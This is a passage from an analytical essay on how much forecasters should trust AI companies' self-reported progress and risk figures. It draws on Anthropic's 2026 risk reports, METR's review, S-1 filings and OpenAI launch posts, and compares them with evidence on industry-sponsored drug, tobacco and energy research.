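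Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in 2024 and continued to expect rapid progress, so a survey that asked only "Do you trust OpenAI?" would be hard to interpret. It should ask about trust in particular kinds of statement, such as benchmark scores or estimates of staff productivity.

Not everyone who expects AI early does so because they trust the companies' reports. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. At the time, the group's model relied on METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete, so a reader who trusted only outside evaluators could have made much the same change.

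Motivated reasoning could affect either side. Employees with shares in an AI company benefit if investors expect rapid progress, while critics known for calling AI overhyped may want to protect their reputations. Lifland and colleagues conclude that developers should urgently slow down, and earlier forecast dates strengthen that argument. Having such a motive does not show that a forecast is insincere. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, have credited companies for disclosures and accepted results that made their own position harder to defend. But a few public statements by prominent people cannot rule out motivated reasoning among forecasters generally.

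### Testing trust by changing the source

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving forecasters the same result and randomly attributing it to a developer or an outside evaluator. The researchers would first record each person's timeline and ask how likely the developer would be to publish such a result if powerful AI were close, and if it were far off. They would then reveal the result and its source, and ask for the timeline again. Some participants should receive evidence of fast progress and others of slow progress, because the explanations predict different responses to bad news.

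| Type of forecaster | Developer reports fast progress | Evaluator reports fast progress | Developer reports slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts both sources | Much earlier | Much earlier | Much later |
| Discounts developers because they exaggerate | Slightly earlier | Much earlier | Much later |
| Reverses developers' claims | Later | Much earlier | Earlier |
| Thinks the result has little bearing on timelines | Little change | Little change | Little change |
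| Does not want AI to arrive soon | Little change | Little change | Much later |

Researchers need the evaluator's report to tell the second and fifth types apart, because both give little weight to good news from developers and a lot to bad. If the source of a report makes no difference to anyone, trust probably doesn't divide forecasters, whatever they say about AI companies. If the source does matter, the experiment will show that trust affects how people read new evidence, but not whether their trust came from their beliefs about AI. To learn that, researchers would have to follow people for several years, starting before they join a company or become known as critics.

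The experiment would need many participants. Suppose changing the source shifts forecasts by 5 percentage points on average, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting the shift with 80% power would take about 140 people per source, or 280 altogether. Showing that the shift is 5 points larger among people who distrust developers would take about four times as many, or roughly 1,100. Few panels of AI experts are that large, so researchers would probably have to show each person several results from different sources.

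The result also has to be one that either source could have produced. Participants would not believe that an outside evaluator had independently measured the loss of a model that only OpenAI could run, and telling them so would be deceptive. The experiment could instead use a score that both a developer and an evaluator have obtained on a public test, so that either attribution would be true. But people have the least need to trust a developer when anyone can repeat the test, so this version would probably underestimate how much trust divides forecasters over the private results that matter most for timelines.

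## Do developers have reason to overstate, understate or stay silent?

A forecaster who distrusts an AI company's claims still has to decide which way to correct them. The company gains when investors, customers or recruits think it is more advanced than it is, and when regulators, rivals or a worried public think it is less advanced. Distrust can therefore lead a careful forecaster to a longer or shorter timeline.

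### What different audiences reward

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed with US regulators on 26 October before its first public sale of shares, had to address most of these audiences at once. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A company that has told investors this has a strong motive to appear to be succeeding.

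In the same filing, Anthropic warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The risk of backlash gives Anthropic a motive to sound calm, and Mowshowitz thinks it played down the danger from AI to resemble a normal company.

OpenAI's reporting choices have made its models look more capable in one case and less capable in another. Its launch post for GPT-4o used a style of prompting that made the model look slightly better than its competitors. Chan also describes an earlier OpenAI test of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, which divided the task into five stages. Experts with access to the model did better at all five stages, and students with access did better at three. By Chan's account, adding the stages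 together gives a statistically significant effect for people with some expertise. OpenAI instead treated each stage as a separate hypothesis, which made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect.

Correcting for multiple tests is ordinary practice, so the choice doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to hide anything. But a reader who assumed that OpenAI always exaggerates what its models can do would have adjusted the weapons result in the wrong direction.

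### METR and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic's public wording made its progress look slower than its private estimate did. In February, one of the company's periodic risk reports rated the risk from automated research as low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation.

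Anthropic published its next report on 14 August. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. The company thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

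The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, crossing the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the acceleration plausibly come from AI and not from more computing power. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

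Anthropic's August statement could be true and still leave readers unable to tell 1.97 from 1.3. It is harder to argue that the company was hiding bad news in general, because the same document disclosed that one of its classifiers, or automated filters, had an unnoticed gap for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the company had revealed alarming information it was not obliged to share. Cautious wording near an awkward threshold explains the August statement at least as well as a policy of concealment does.

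METR's own assessment followed on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks. It also reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

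Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders could not see part of the rise. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The multiple fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, and METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

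Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, so readers could not weigh most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which conclusions depended on the redacted material. It warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, refused to give the unredacted report even to a committee of the British Parliament. White's letter in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) says that the company broadly agrees with METR and accepts that the redactions make "it hard for others to verify METR's work".

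Meanwhile Anthropic had changed its position on the threshold, as Zinner (2026) documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In an amended S-1 from early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a document dated 9 November, it said it did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a second amendment, filed on 10 November, it said that it had now met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research. But anyone who took "met" to mean that Anthropic had measured a doubling would have read too much into it, and readers in August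 could have read too little into "not yet".

A calculation shows how the August statement could divide people who all distrusted Anthropic. Three hypothetical readers start by thinking that speed-ups of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are equally likely, for an average of 1.6. They disagree about how likely Anthropic would be to write "significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast" at each speed-up. The probabilities are invented.

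| Reader | Chance of the statement if the speed-up is 1.2 | If it is 1.6 | If it is 2.0 | Average estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it at face value | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.56 |
| Suspects exaggeration for investors | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.37 |
| Suspects caution for regulators | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.82 |

The trusting reader hardly changes their forecast, while the two distrustful readers change theirs in opposite directions and end up disagreeing with each other more than either does with the trusting reader. In this case, the third reader came closest to Anthropic's private estimate.

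### Does hype signal weakness?

Some sceptics go further and suspect that companies announce the most when they have the least to show. On this view, a company with a real advance would keep quiet to protect it, while one that had stalled would make announcements to hold on to its investors. The company would then be anti-reliable, meaning more likely to claim progress when it had made none, and a forecaster who believed this would have reason to treat such a claim as evidence against progress.

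Announcing an advance should lower readers' confidence that it is real only if secrecy and bluffing are both common. Suppose a company with a real advance announces it half the time, and a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the company has one. If a stalled company would make the same announcement 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.83, and the reader should drop to 45% on hearing it. If a stalled company would bluff only 30% of the time, the ratio is 1.67 and the reader should rise to 63%, even though a company with a real advance still stays silent half the time.

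How common bluffing is depends on the type of claim. A stalled company can easily predict great progress for next year, but it would soon be exposed if it bluffed about a model that customers will try next week or a proof that a computer will check overnight. The argument that bluffing is common is therefore most plausible for vague forecasts and least plausible for claims outsiders can test.

It also confuses secrecy about a method with secrecy about a result. Anthropic's redactions are good evidence that a company will hide details that could help its rivals, but Anthropic still allowed METR to publish the conclusion. A company can impress investors by announcing how fast it is progressing without revealing its methods to rivals.

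The need for money does not clearly separate stalled companies from successful ones. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares during the period in which METR found it accelerating. OpenAI's case is more suggestive. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, published by Fortune in December 2026, says that the company's annualized revenue had barely changed in two months, and OpenAI released its striking loss curve during those months. However, flat sales don't mean that research has stalled, and Anthropic published its own curve less than two weeks later.

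Events at Anthropic count against the argument. Insiders had said for months that progress was fast. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. A reader who had treated the insiders' enthusiasm as evidence against fast progress would have been even further from METR's estimate than Greenblatt.

Still, this evidence comes from one company in one year. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, and researchers would also need to examine stalled companies to learn how often they bluff. Until they do, a reader could defend applying reversal to a vague promise from a company visibly short of money, but would have little basis for applying it to the whole industry.

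### What an unpublished result means

Economists have a well-known argument that silence is a sign of weakness. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show why buyers should expect the worst of a seller that withholds a fact it could prove.

In a simple model, AI companies know their scores on a test, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and a company can withhold its score but not falsify it. If readers assumed that silent companies averaged 50, every company above 50 would publish. Readers would then realise that the remaining silent companies averaged 25, so every company above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only a company with a score of zero had no reason to publish.

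This unravelling stops early if readers aren't sure that the company has a result to withhold. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it never ran the test. Companies with scores below 31 can then stay silent, because readers will allow for that chance and guess 31. Publishing may also harm the company, for example by helping a rival. If that harm is as bad as losing 20 points in readers' estimates, companies scoring below 40 stay silent even when readers know they ran the test, and readers should guess 20.

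The reasoning also assumes that the company wants readers to believe its score is high. On a test of whether a model can help make weapons, it presumably wants them to believe the score is low, so a missing score should make readers worry that it was high. When a company says nothing about how much AI speeds up its research, readers may not know whether it is hiding a low figure that would disappoint investors or a high one that would attract regulators, so they have no good reason to revise their estimates in either direction.

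Benchmarks missing from a launch table fit the theory much better. Chan noticed that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 on the other four. These were familiar public tests that OpenAI could easily have run, and customers wanted high scores. Readers should therefore have lowered their estimates of GPT-4o's scores on the missing four, but only somewhat, because OpenAI may have considered a few of them outdated. Readers can't draw the same inference about a company's private tests, because outsiders don't know which ones exist.

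A table of a developer's best scores can still be informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), by the economists Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, compares the best results from a larger set with the same number of results drawn at random, and finds that the selected results can be more informative, depending on how the errors are distributed.

A company might run ten equally good tests of the same ability and publish only the highest score. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the published score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. A reader who knows there were ten tests can subtract the 4.6. The typical error is then 1.8 points, compared with 3 for a single test chosen at random, because the highest of ten scores varies less from one set of tests to the next than a single score does.

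To make the correction, the reader needs to know how many tests the company ran. The correction is to subtract 1.7 points if the company picked the better of two results and 6.7 if it picked the best of fifty. Selection can also destroy information if the tests occasionally produce freak high scores, because the company will publish those. The benchmarks in a real launch table measure different abilities, so the calculation applies more directly to a company that repeats one benchmark and reports its best run. In general, though, suspected cherry-picking is a reason to discount a score but not to ignore it.

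Anthropic's redactions differ from a missing benchmark because METR saw the redacted material. A reader who trusts METR can accept that this material, taken together, informed METR's conclusions, and need not suspect that Anthropic removed it because it contradicted them. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published argument. A reader who doubts METR, or doubts that Anthropic showed it everything relevant, can't draw that conclusion.

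### Does the threat of a lawsuit make a claim more credible?

Anthropic made its statements about the threshold in its S-1, a registration statement. Once a registration statement takes effect, the Securities Act of 1933 can make a company owe investors damages if the document contains a material falsehood or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Before the S-1 took effect, Anthropic could still correct mistakes by amending it.

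The law does seem to make developers disclose bad news. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after a second-quarter profit of $974 million. A company could have left such a loss out of a blog post.

Accountants can check an operating loss, which is a precise fact about the past, but Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold was a judgement about the future. Under US law, a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong is not usually a false statement, though a company can still be liable if it omits facts investors would need about the basis for the opinion. To sue successfully over the threshold, investors would probably have to show that Anthropic didn't believe its determination or had hidden something important about how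 it was made.

Companies also have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because investors seldom sue over a risk the company warned them about. The phrase "may imminently meet" could have been a lawyer's precaution as much as a boast. Legal exposure therefore makes the accounts in a filing much more credible than a press release, but the warnings in it only slightly more so. The determination of 10 November falls between the two, because Anthropic committed itself to more than a possibility but did not claim to have measured anything.

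The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law against deceiving consumers, also puts legal pressure on developers. CBS News reported in October that the commission had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly including material on safety incidents and safeguards (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

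Investigators who can compel a company to hand over internal documents can compare them with its public statements, so the company takes a greater risk if it claims safeguards it doesn't have. But the investigation does not establish that either company deceived anyone, and it may also persuade their lawyers that publishing less is safest. Forecasters would then see fewer false statements, but they would also have less true information to learn from.

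### True numbers and shifting definitions

A company can mislead readers without publishing a false number, and lawsuits and audits may not prevent it. In September 2026, many news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. The following month, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) put it at about $50 billion. Sources explained that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

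If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and the cloud company passes $30 on to OpenAI, OpenAI could report revenue of either $100 or $30. Either would be accurate if it explained which it meant, and the higher figure allowed a fairer comparison with Anthropic. But someone who compared September's $70 billion with October's $50 billion without knowing the definitions would conclude that OpenAI's sales had collapsed, when the difference came from how the sales were counted.

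Forecasters face the same difficulty with Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because writing code is only part of the job. But if the new code is as good as the old and no more long-winded, every economic model in Kwa's analysis implies that AI coding tools alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

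Two forecasters could therefore agree that Anthropic counted its code correctly, yet one might take the report to mean an eightfold gain in research and the other little more than a twofold gain. More trust in Anthropic's honesty would not resolve their disagreement, but a clear account of what the company counted might.

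## What do drug, tobacco and energy research suggest about company-reported results?

Drug, tobacco and energy companies, like AI developers, have had reasons to shape what the public learns about their products, and researchers have sometimes been able to check their reports against regulators' files, internal memos or later events. Studies of drug companies' reports give good grounds for discounting a company's favourable results, but not for treating them as evidence of the opposite. Tobacco companies' denials of harm deserved almost no weight. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming accurately while its executives publicly cast doubt on it.

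### How much does sponsorship change a drug trial's results?

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the main review of company-sponsored research by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It draws on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and for the second as low.

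Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug, so sloppy methods don't explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results. A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect the drug to work.

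The likelihood ratio depends heavily on which of these explanations is right. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent trials are favourable 80% of the time when a drug works and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Independent trials are then favourable 50% of the time overall, and sponsored trials 63.5% of the time (1.27 × 50%).

| What sponsorship does | Favourable if the drug works | Favourable if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio of a favourable result | Likelihood ratio of an unfavourable result |
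|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an independent trial) | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |
| Adds only false positives | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 0.38 |
| Turns 27% of unfavourable results into favourable ones | 85% | 42% | 2.1 | 0.25 |
| Selects better drugs for testing | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |

If false positives explain the whole excess, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.7 (1.4 to 2.2 across Cochrane's confidence interval). If companies test better drugs, the ratio stays at 4, but 72.5% of the drugs they test would have to work. The third row may be closest to how selective reporting works, since a company with a disappointing trial often can't tell whether the drug failed or the result was bad luck. In that row, an unfavorable result from a company is just as strong evidence as one from an independent researcher.

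All these ratios for favourable results are above 1, so they support discounting companies' favourable results, not reversal, which would mean treating them as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Cochrane's figure can't strictly rule out reversal, because it averages over drugs that work and drugs that don't. But for a favourable result to count against a drug, sponsored trials of drugs that work would have to succeed less than 63.5% of the time, compared with 80% for independent trials, and it is hard to see why company funding would make effective drugs look worse.

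Two careful readers could accept Cochrane's figure and still disagree about how far to trust companies. Suppose both are 25% confident that a drug works before they see a favourable sponsored trial. A reader who attributes Cochrane's figure to companies testing better drugs, and has already allowed for this in the 25%, would become 57% confident after seeing the trial. One who attributes it to false positives would become only 36% confident. To choose between these explanations, we need evidence that separates good products from biased reporting.

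*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* reports that, among reviews of research on artificially sweetened drinks and body weight, all four funded by competing industries reached conclusions unfavourable to the sweeteners. This is a very small sample, but it suggests that the direction of the bias depends on what the sponsor sells. An AI developer's tests of its rivals' models therefore deserve as much caution as its tests of its own.

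### Choosing the question and the comparison

A company can get a favourable result honestly by choosing what to compare its product with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that most of the industry-funded trials in a 2006 overview compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can show that a drug is better than nothing, but a doctor usually needs to know whether it is better than a competitor's.

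The choice of question can also distract people from an awkward answer. The same article describes a survey of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% concerned lack of physical activity and only 10% concerned highly processed food. The research on exercise may be sound, but it doesn't help anyone learn whether the sponsors' products cause obesity.

AI developers make similar choices when they pick benchmarks, prompts and competing models. In a mild example, OpenAI compared GPT-4o with models that had received a different style of prompt. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) uses studies from Meta, the owner of Facebook, to show that technology companies also choose their statistical standards. One Meta study of benefits to well-being accepted results with a p-value below .1. A collaboration on the 2020 US election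 found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump after people withdrew from the platform, with a p-value of .015. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was .076, which the researchers treated as not significant.

The correction is defensible, as it was in OpenAI's biological weapons test. The problem is that the standard was looser for a benefit than for a possible harm. A reader who checked only one of the studies would find nothing improper.

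Readers can often correct for a biased comparison because it doesn't distort the reported number. If a developer compares its newest model with a rival's model from the year before, a forecaster can look up the score of the rival's current model, unless the developer designed the test and keeps it private.

### Publishing selectively

Selective publication is unusually easy to see in antidepressant research because drug companies must report all their main trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to win approval, whether or not they publish them. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the matching journal articles. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies had published 37 of these, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Of the 36 that the FDA considered negative or questionable,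 22 were unpublished and 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive outcome. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 positive.

This comparison rules out better drugs as the explanation for the gap, because a drug's quality can't make the same trial positive in a journal and negative in the FDA's files. It doesn't show how much of the gap is due to sponsorship, since independent researchers also leave disappointing results unpublished. All 12 drugs won approval, so the study doesn't show how companies report on drugs that fail.

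The published articles were still informative. 97% of the positive trials were published as positive, compared with 31% of the others, so a positive article had a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in favour of the trial having been positive. Missing articles were even more informative, because 22 of the 23 unpublished trials had been negative or questionable. But readers could learn from a missing article only if they knew that the trial had taken place.

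Journals also exaggerated the drugs' effect by about a third. The effect size, which is the difference between the drug and placebo groups in standard deviations, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. If outcomes follow a bell curve, someone on the drug would do better than someone on placebo 61% of the time by the first figure and 59% by the second. The drugs did beat placebo on average, so a reader who took the companies' claims as evidence that the drugs didn't work would have been wrong.

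Companies can hide a bad result even when they publish it. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examines the same 74 trials and reports that 32 had no article of their own, although 23 of these appeared in papers that combined several trials. Only 5% of such papers reached a negative conclusion, always about safety. An AI developer could similarly hide a weak score in planning by publishing an average over many benchmarks that includes a strong score in mathematics.

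Reporting seems to have improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Companies reported 47% of the negative trials as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs, and the exaggeration in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Since 2005, leading journals have required researchers to register trials before starting them, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part, though lawsuits and bad publicity may also have contributed.

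The average covers drugs with very different records. Companies failed to report eight of the newer negative trials openly, of which five tested vilazodone and three tested one other drug. For the remaining two drugs, the journals and the FDA's files agreed almost perfectly. Someone who applied one discount to the whole industry would have trusted the reports on those two drugs too little and the reports on vilazodone too much. Applying one discount to all AI developers could easily lead to the same errors.

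In AI, the counterparts are benchmarks missing from a launch table and scores picked from many runs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar problem with a study Facebook published, in which a measure against hate speech appeared to work. They know of no study Facebook has published of a measure that failed, so outsiders can't tell whether this was the company's first attempt or only the first to succeed.

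### Putting a favourable interpretation on sound data

Companies can also report their data accurately but draw conclusions that the data don't support. In six of the papers that Cochrane reviewed, researchers had checked whether studies' conclusions matched their results. Sponsored studies were 0.83 times as likely as others to have conclusions that matched (0.70 to 0.98).

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* follows 105 antidepressant trials, of which the FDA considered 52 negative or questionable. Of those 52, 25 were published in a journal. Ten of the 25 were presented as positive because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or changed the main outcome. Another five were reported as negative in the article, but the abstract concluded that the treatment was effective. Someone who read only abstracts would therefore have recognised 10 of the 52 as negative.

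For AI, the equivalent is a launch post whose headline claims more than its table of scores supports. In Chan's experience, the specific scores in press releases are usually right but the headlines are often misleading, which fits the drug evidence well. A forecaster can avoid much of this bias by ignoring the headline and reading the table.

Evidence that funding affects researchers' tone is weaker. In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) studied reports from 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They used a program called VADER to score how positive 1,168,194 sentences about particular energy sources were. Centres heavily funded by fossil fuel companies wrote about natural gas as positively as the gas industry's trade groups did. Centres less dependent on such money were more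 positive about solar and hydro power than about gas.

VADER measures the tone of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, point out that it gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." They took 1,556 sentences about gas from Columbia University's energy centre, which Almond and colleagues had classed as fossil-funded, and used ChatGPT to classify each sentence's attitude to gas. VADER rated 68% of the sentences positive, while ChatGPT rated 24% positive and 65% neutral. About a third of the sentences were fragments of tables, page headers and references.

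Bordoff and Heal also object that the Columbia centre studies energy markets and geopolitics, while many of the comparison centres focus on climate change. And centres with less fossil-fuel funding wrote more favourably about oil, the opposite of what one would expect if money explained the results.

Bordoff works at the Columbia centre, so he has an interest in the answer too. He and Heal also used ChatGPT only on Columbia's sentences. If it had rated 10% of the other centres' sentences as positive, a large gap would remain. But VADER's failure on their example is easy to verify, and their objection about oil relies on the original study's results. Almond and colleagues' finding is therefore a poor basis for estimating how far funding sways researchers. There is little other evidence for energy, since Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* describes a review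 that found a shortage of research on the other ways fossil fuel money might influence universities.

### Concealing what the company knows

ExxonMobil's case is different because the company's own research was good. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examines 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists. It compares the 16 temperature projections in them, dating from 1977 to 2003, with what happened. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on how one counts projections that appeared together. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as projections by academic and government scientists.

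The company's leaders gave the public a very different impression. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still emphasising uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

However, five of the 12 ExxonMobil documents containing projections were papers in scientific publications, and one of these, published in 1985, contained the projection that best matched later temperatures. Anyone who ignored everything from ExxonMobil would have missed some excellent forecasts. Trusting its scientists' papers more than its executives' statements would have worked much better than applying a single level of trust to the whole company.

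The critics have interests of their own. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work of Supran and colleagues, and two of the three authors disclose that they had given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies. This hardly matters for the projections, which anyone can compare with the temperature record, but somewhat more for the choice of which public statements to quote.

A similar case in AI would be a developer that knew its models were improving faster, or were more dangerous, than it told the public. In a much milder example, Anthropic said in August that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of its research, when its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times. In a stronger example from social media, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite internal Meta research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health, which became public only because an employee, Frances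 Haugen, leaked it.

### Was tobacco an exception?

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. They tested whether an article's quality, peer review, topic, year or links to the tobacco industry predicted the conclusion that passive smoking is harmless, and only industry links did. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that the odds of this conclusion were 88.4 times as high for articles with such links (confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

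If 10% of the other reviewers had called passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91% of those with industry links did, which is nine times the share, not 88 times. Converted to an odds ratio, Cochrane's figure for drugs is about 1.7 if half of independent trials are favourable. Research on milk, juice and soft drinks falls between the two. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes a study in which the odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had paid for the research.

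Part of this range comes from comparing different kinds of work. Researchers running a trial have to report what happened to their patients, while reviewers can choose which studies to include and how to weigh them. The tobacco figure would probably be lower if Barnes and Bero had looked at experiments instead of reviews.

Still, the figure implies that a reader in the 1990s could have ignored the industry's reviews and lost almost no information. Passive smoking is harmful, so the 91% is an estimate of how often industry reviewers would call a harmful product harmless. Even if they always called a harmless product harmless, the likelihood ratio in favor of harmlessness would be at most 1 / 0.91, or about 1.1. Using the lower end of the confidence interval raises that limit to about 1.5.

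Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that show how the industry influenced research. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting describe a plan for scientists and lawyers to review or conduct research in order to "keep the controversy alive". Lawyers chose which projects to fund. A German laboratory owned by Philip Morris found that the smoke from a burning cigarette's tip is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but did not publish the finding. Investigators for the US Congress found that a study supporting ventilation as an alternative to smoking bans contained altered and fabricated data.

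Tobacco may be a case where reversal makes sense. Companies seldom pay for research showing that a product is safe unless someone has suggested that it isn't. If they fund such research for 90% of harmful products and 30% of harmless ones, because scientists raise fewer alarms about the harmless ones, its existence has a likelihood ratio of one third in favour of safety. Someone who thought a product was 50% likely to be safe should then lower that to 25% on learning of the research. This reasoning passes the silence test, because it is also sensible to treat the absence of such research as evidence that a product is safe.

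However, only people who haven't heard the original alarm can treat the campaign as evidence of harm. If companies deny every alarm, justified or not, someone who already knows about the alarm learns nothing more from the denial. That person should ignore the denial and read the independent research.

The tobacco industry may look exceptional partly because outsiders have read its internal files, which Bero notes they can't do for most industries. Exxon's memos and the asbestos industry's letters suggest that at least some other companies behaved similarly when research threatened their main product. Most drug companies, by contrast, sell many products and can survive the failure of one. By this reasoning, an AI developer would be most likely to behave like a tobacco company if research threatened its whole business, for example by showing that all models of a certain kind were unsafe.

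### Industry money in AI research

Company money is common in AI research. Bosten and Kleinberg's *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share rose to more than one in three in 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta.

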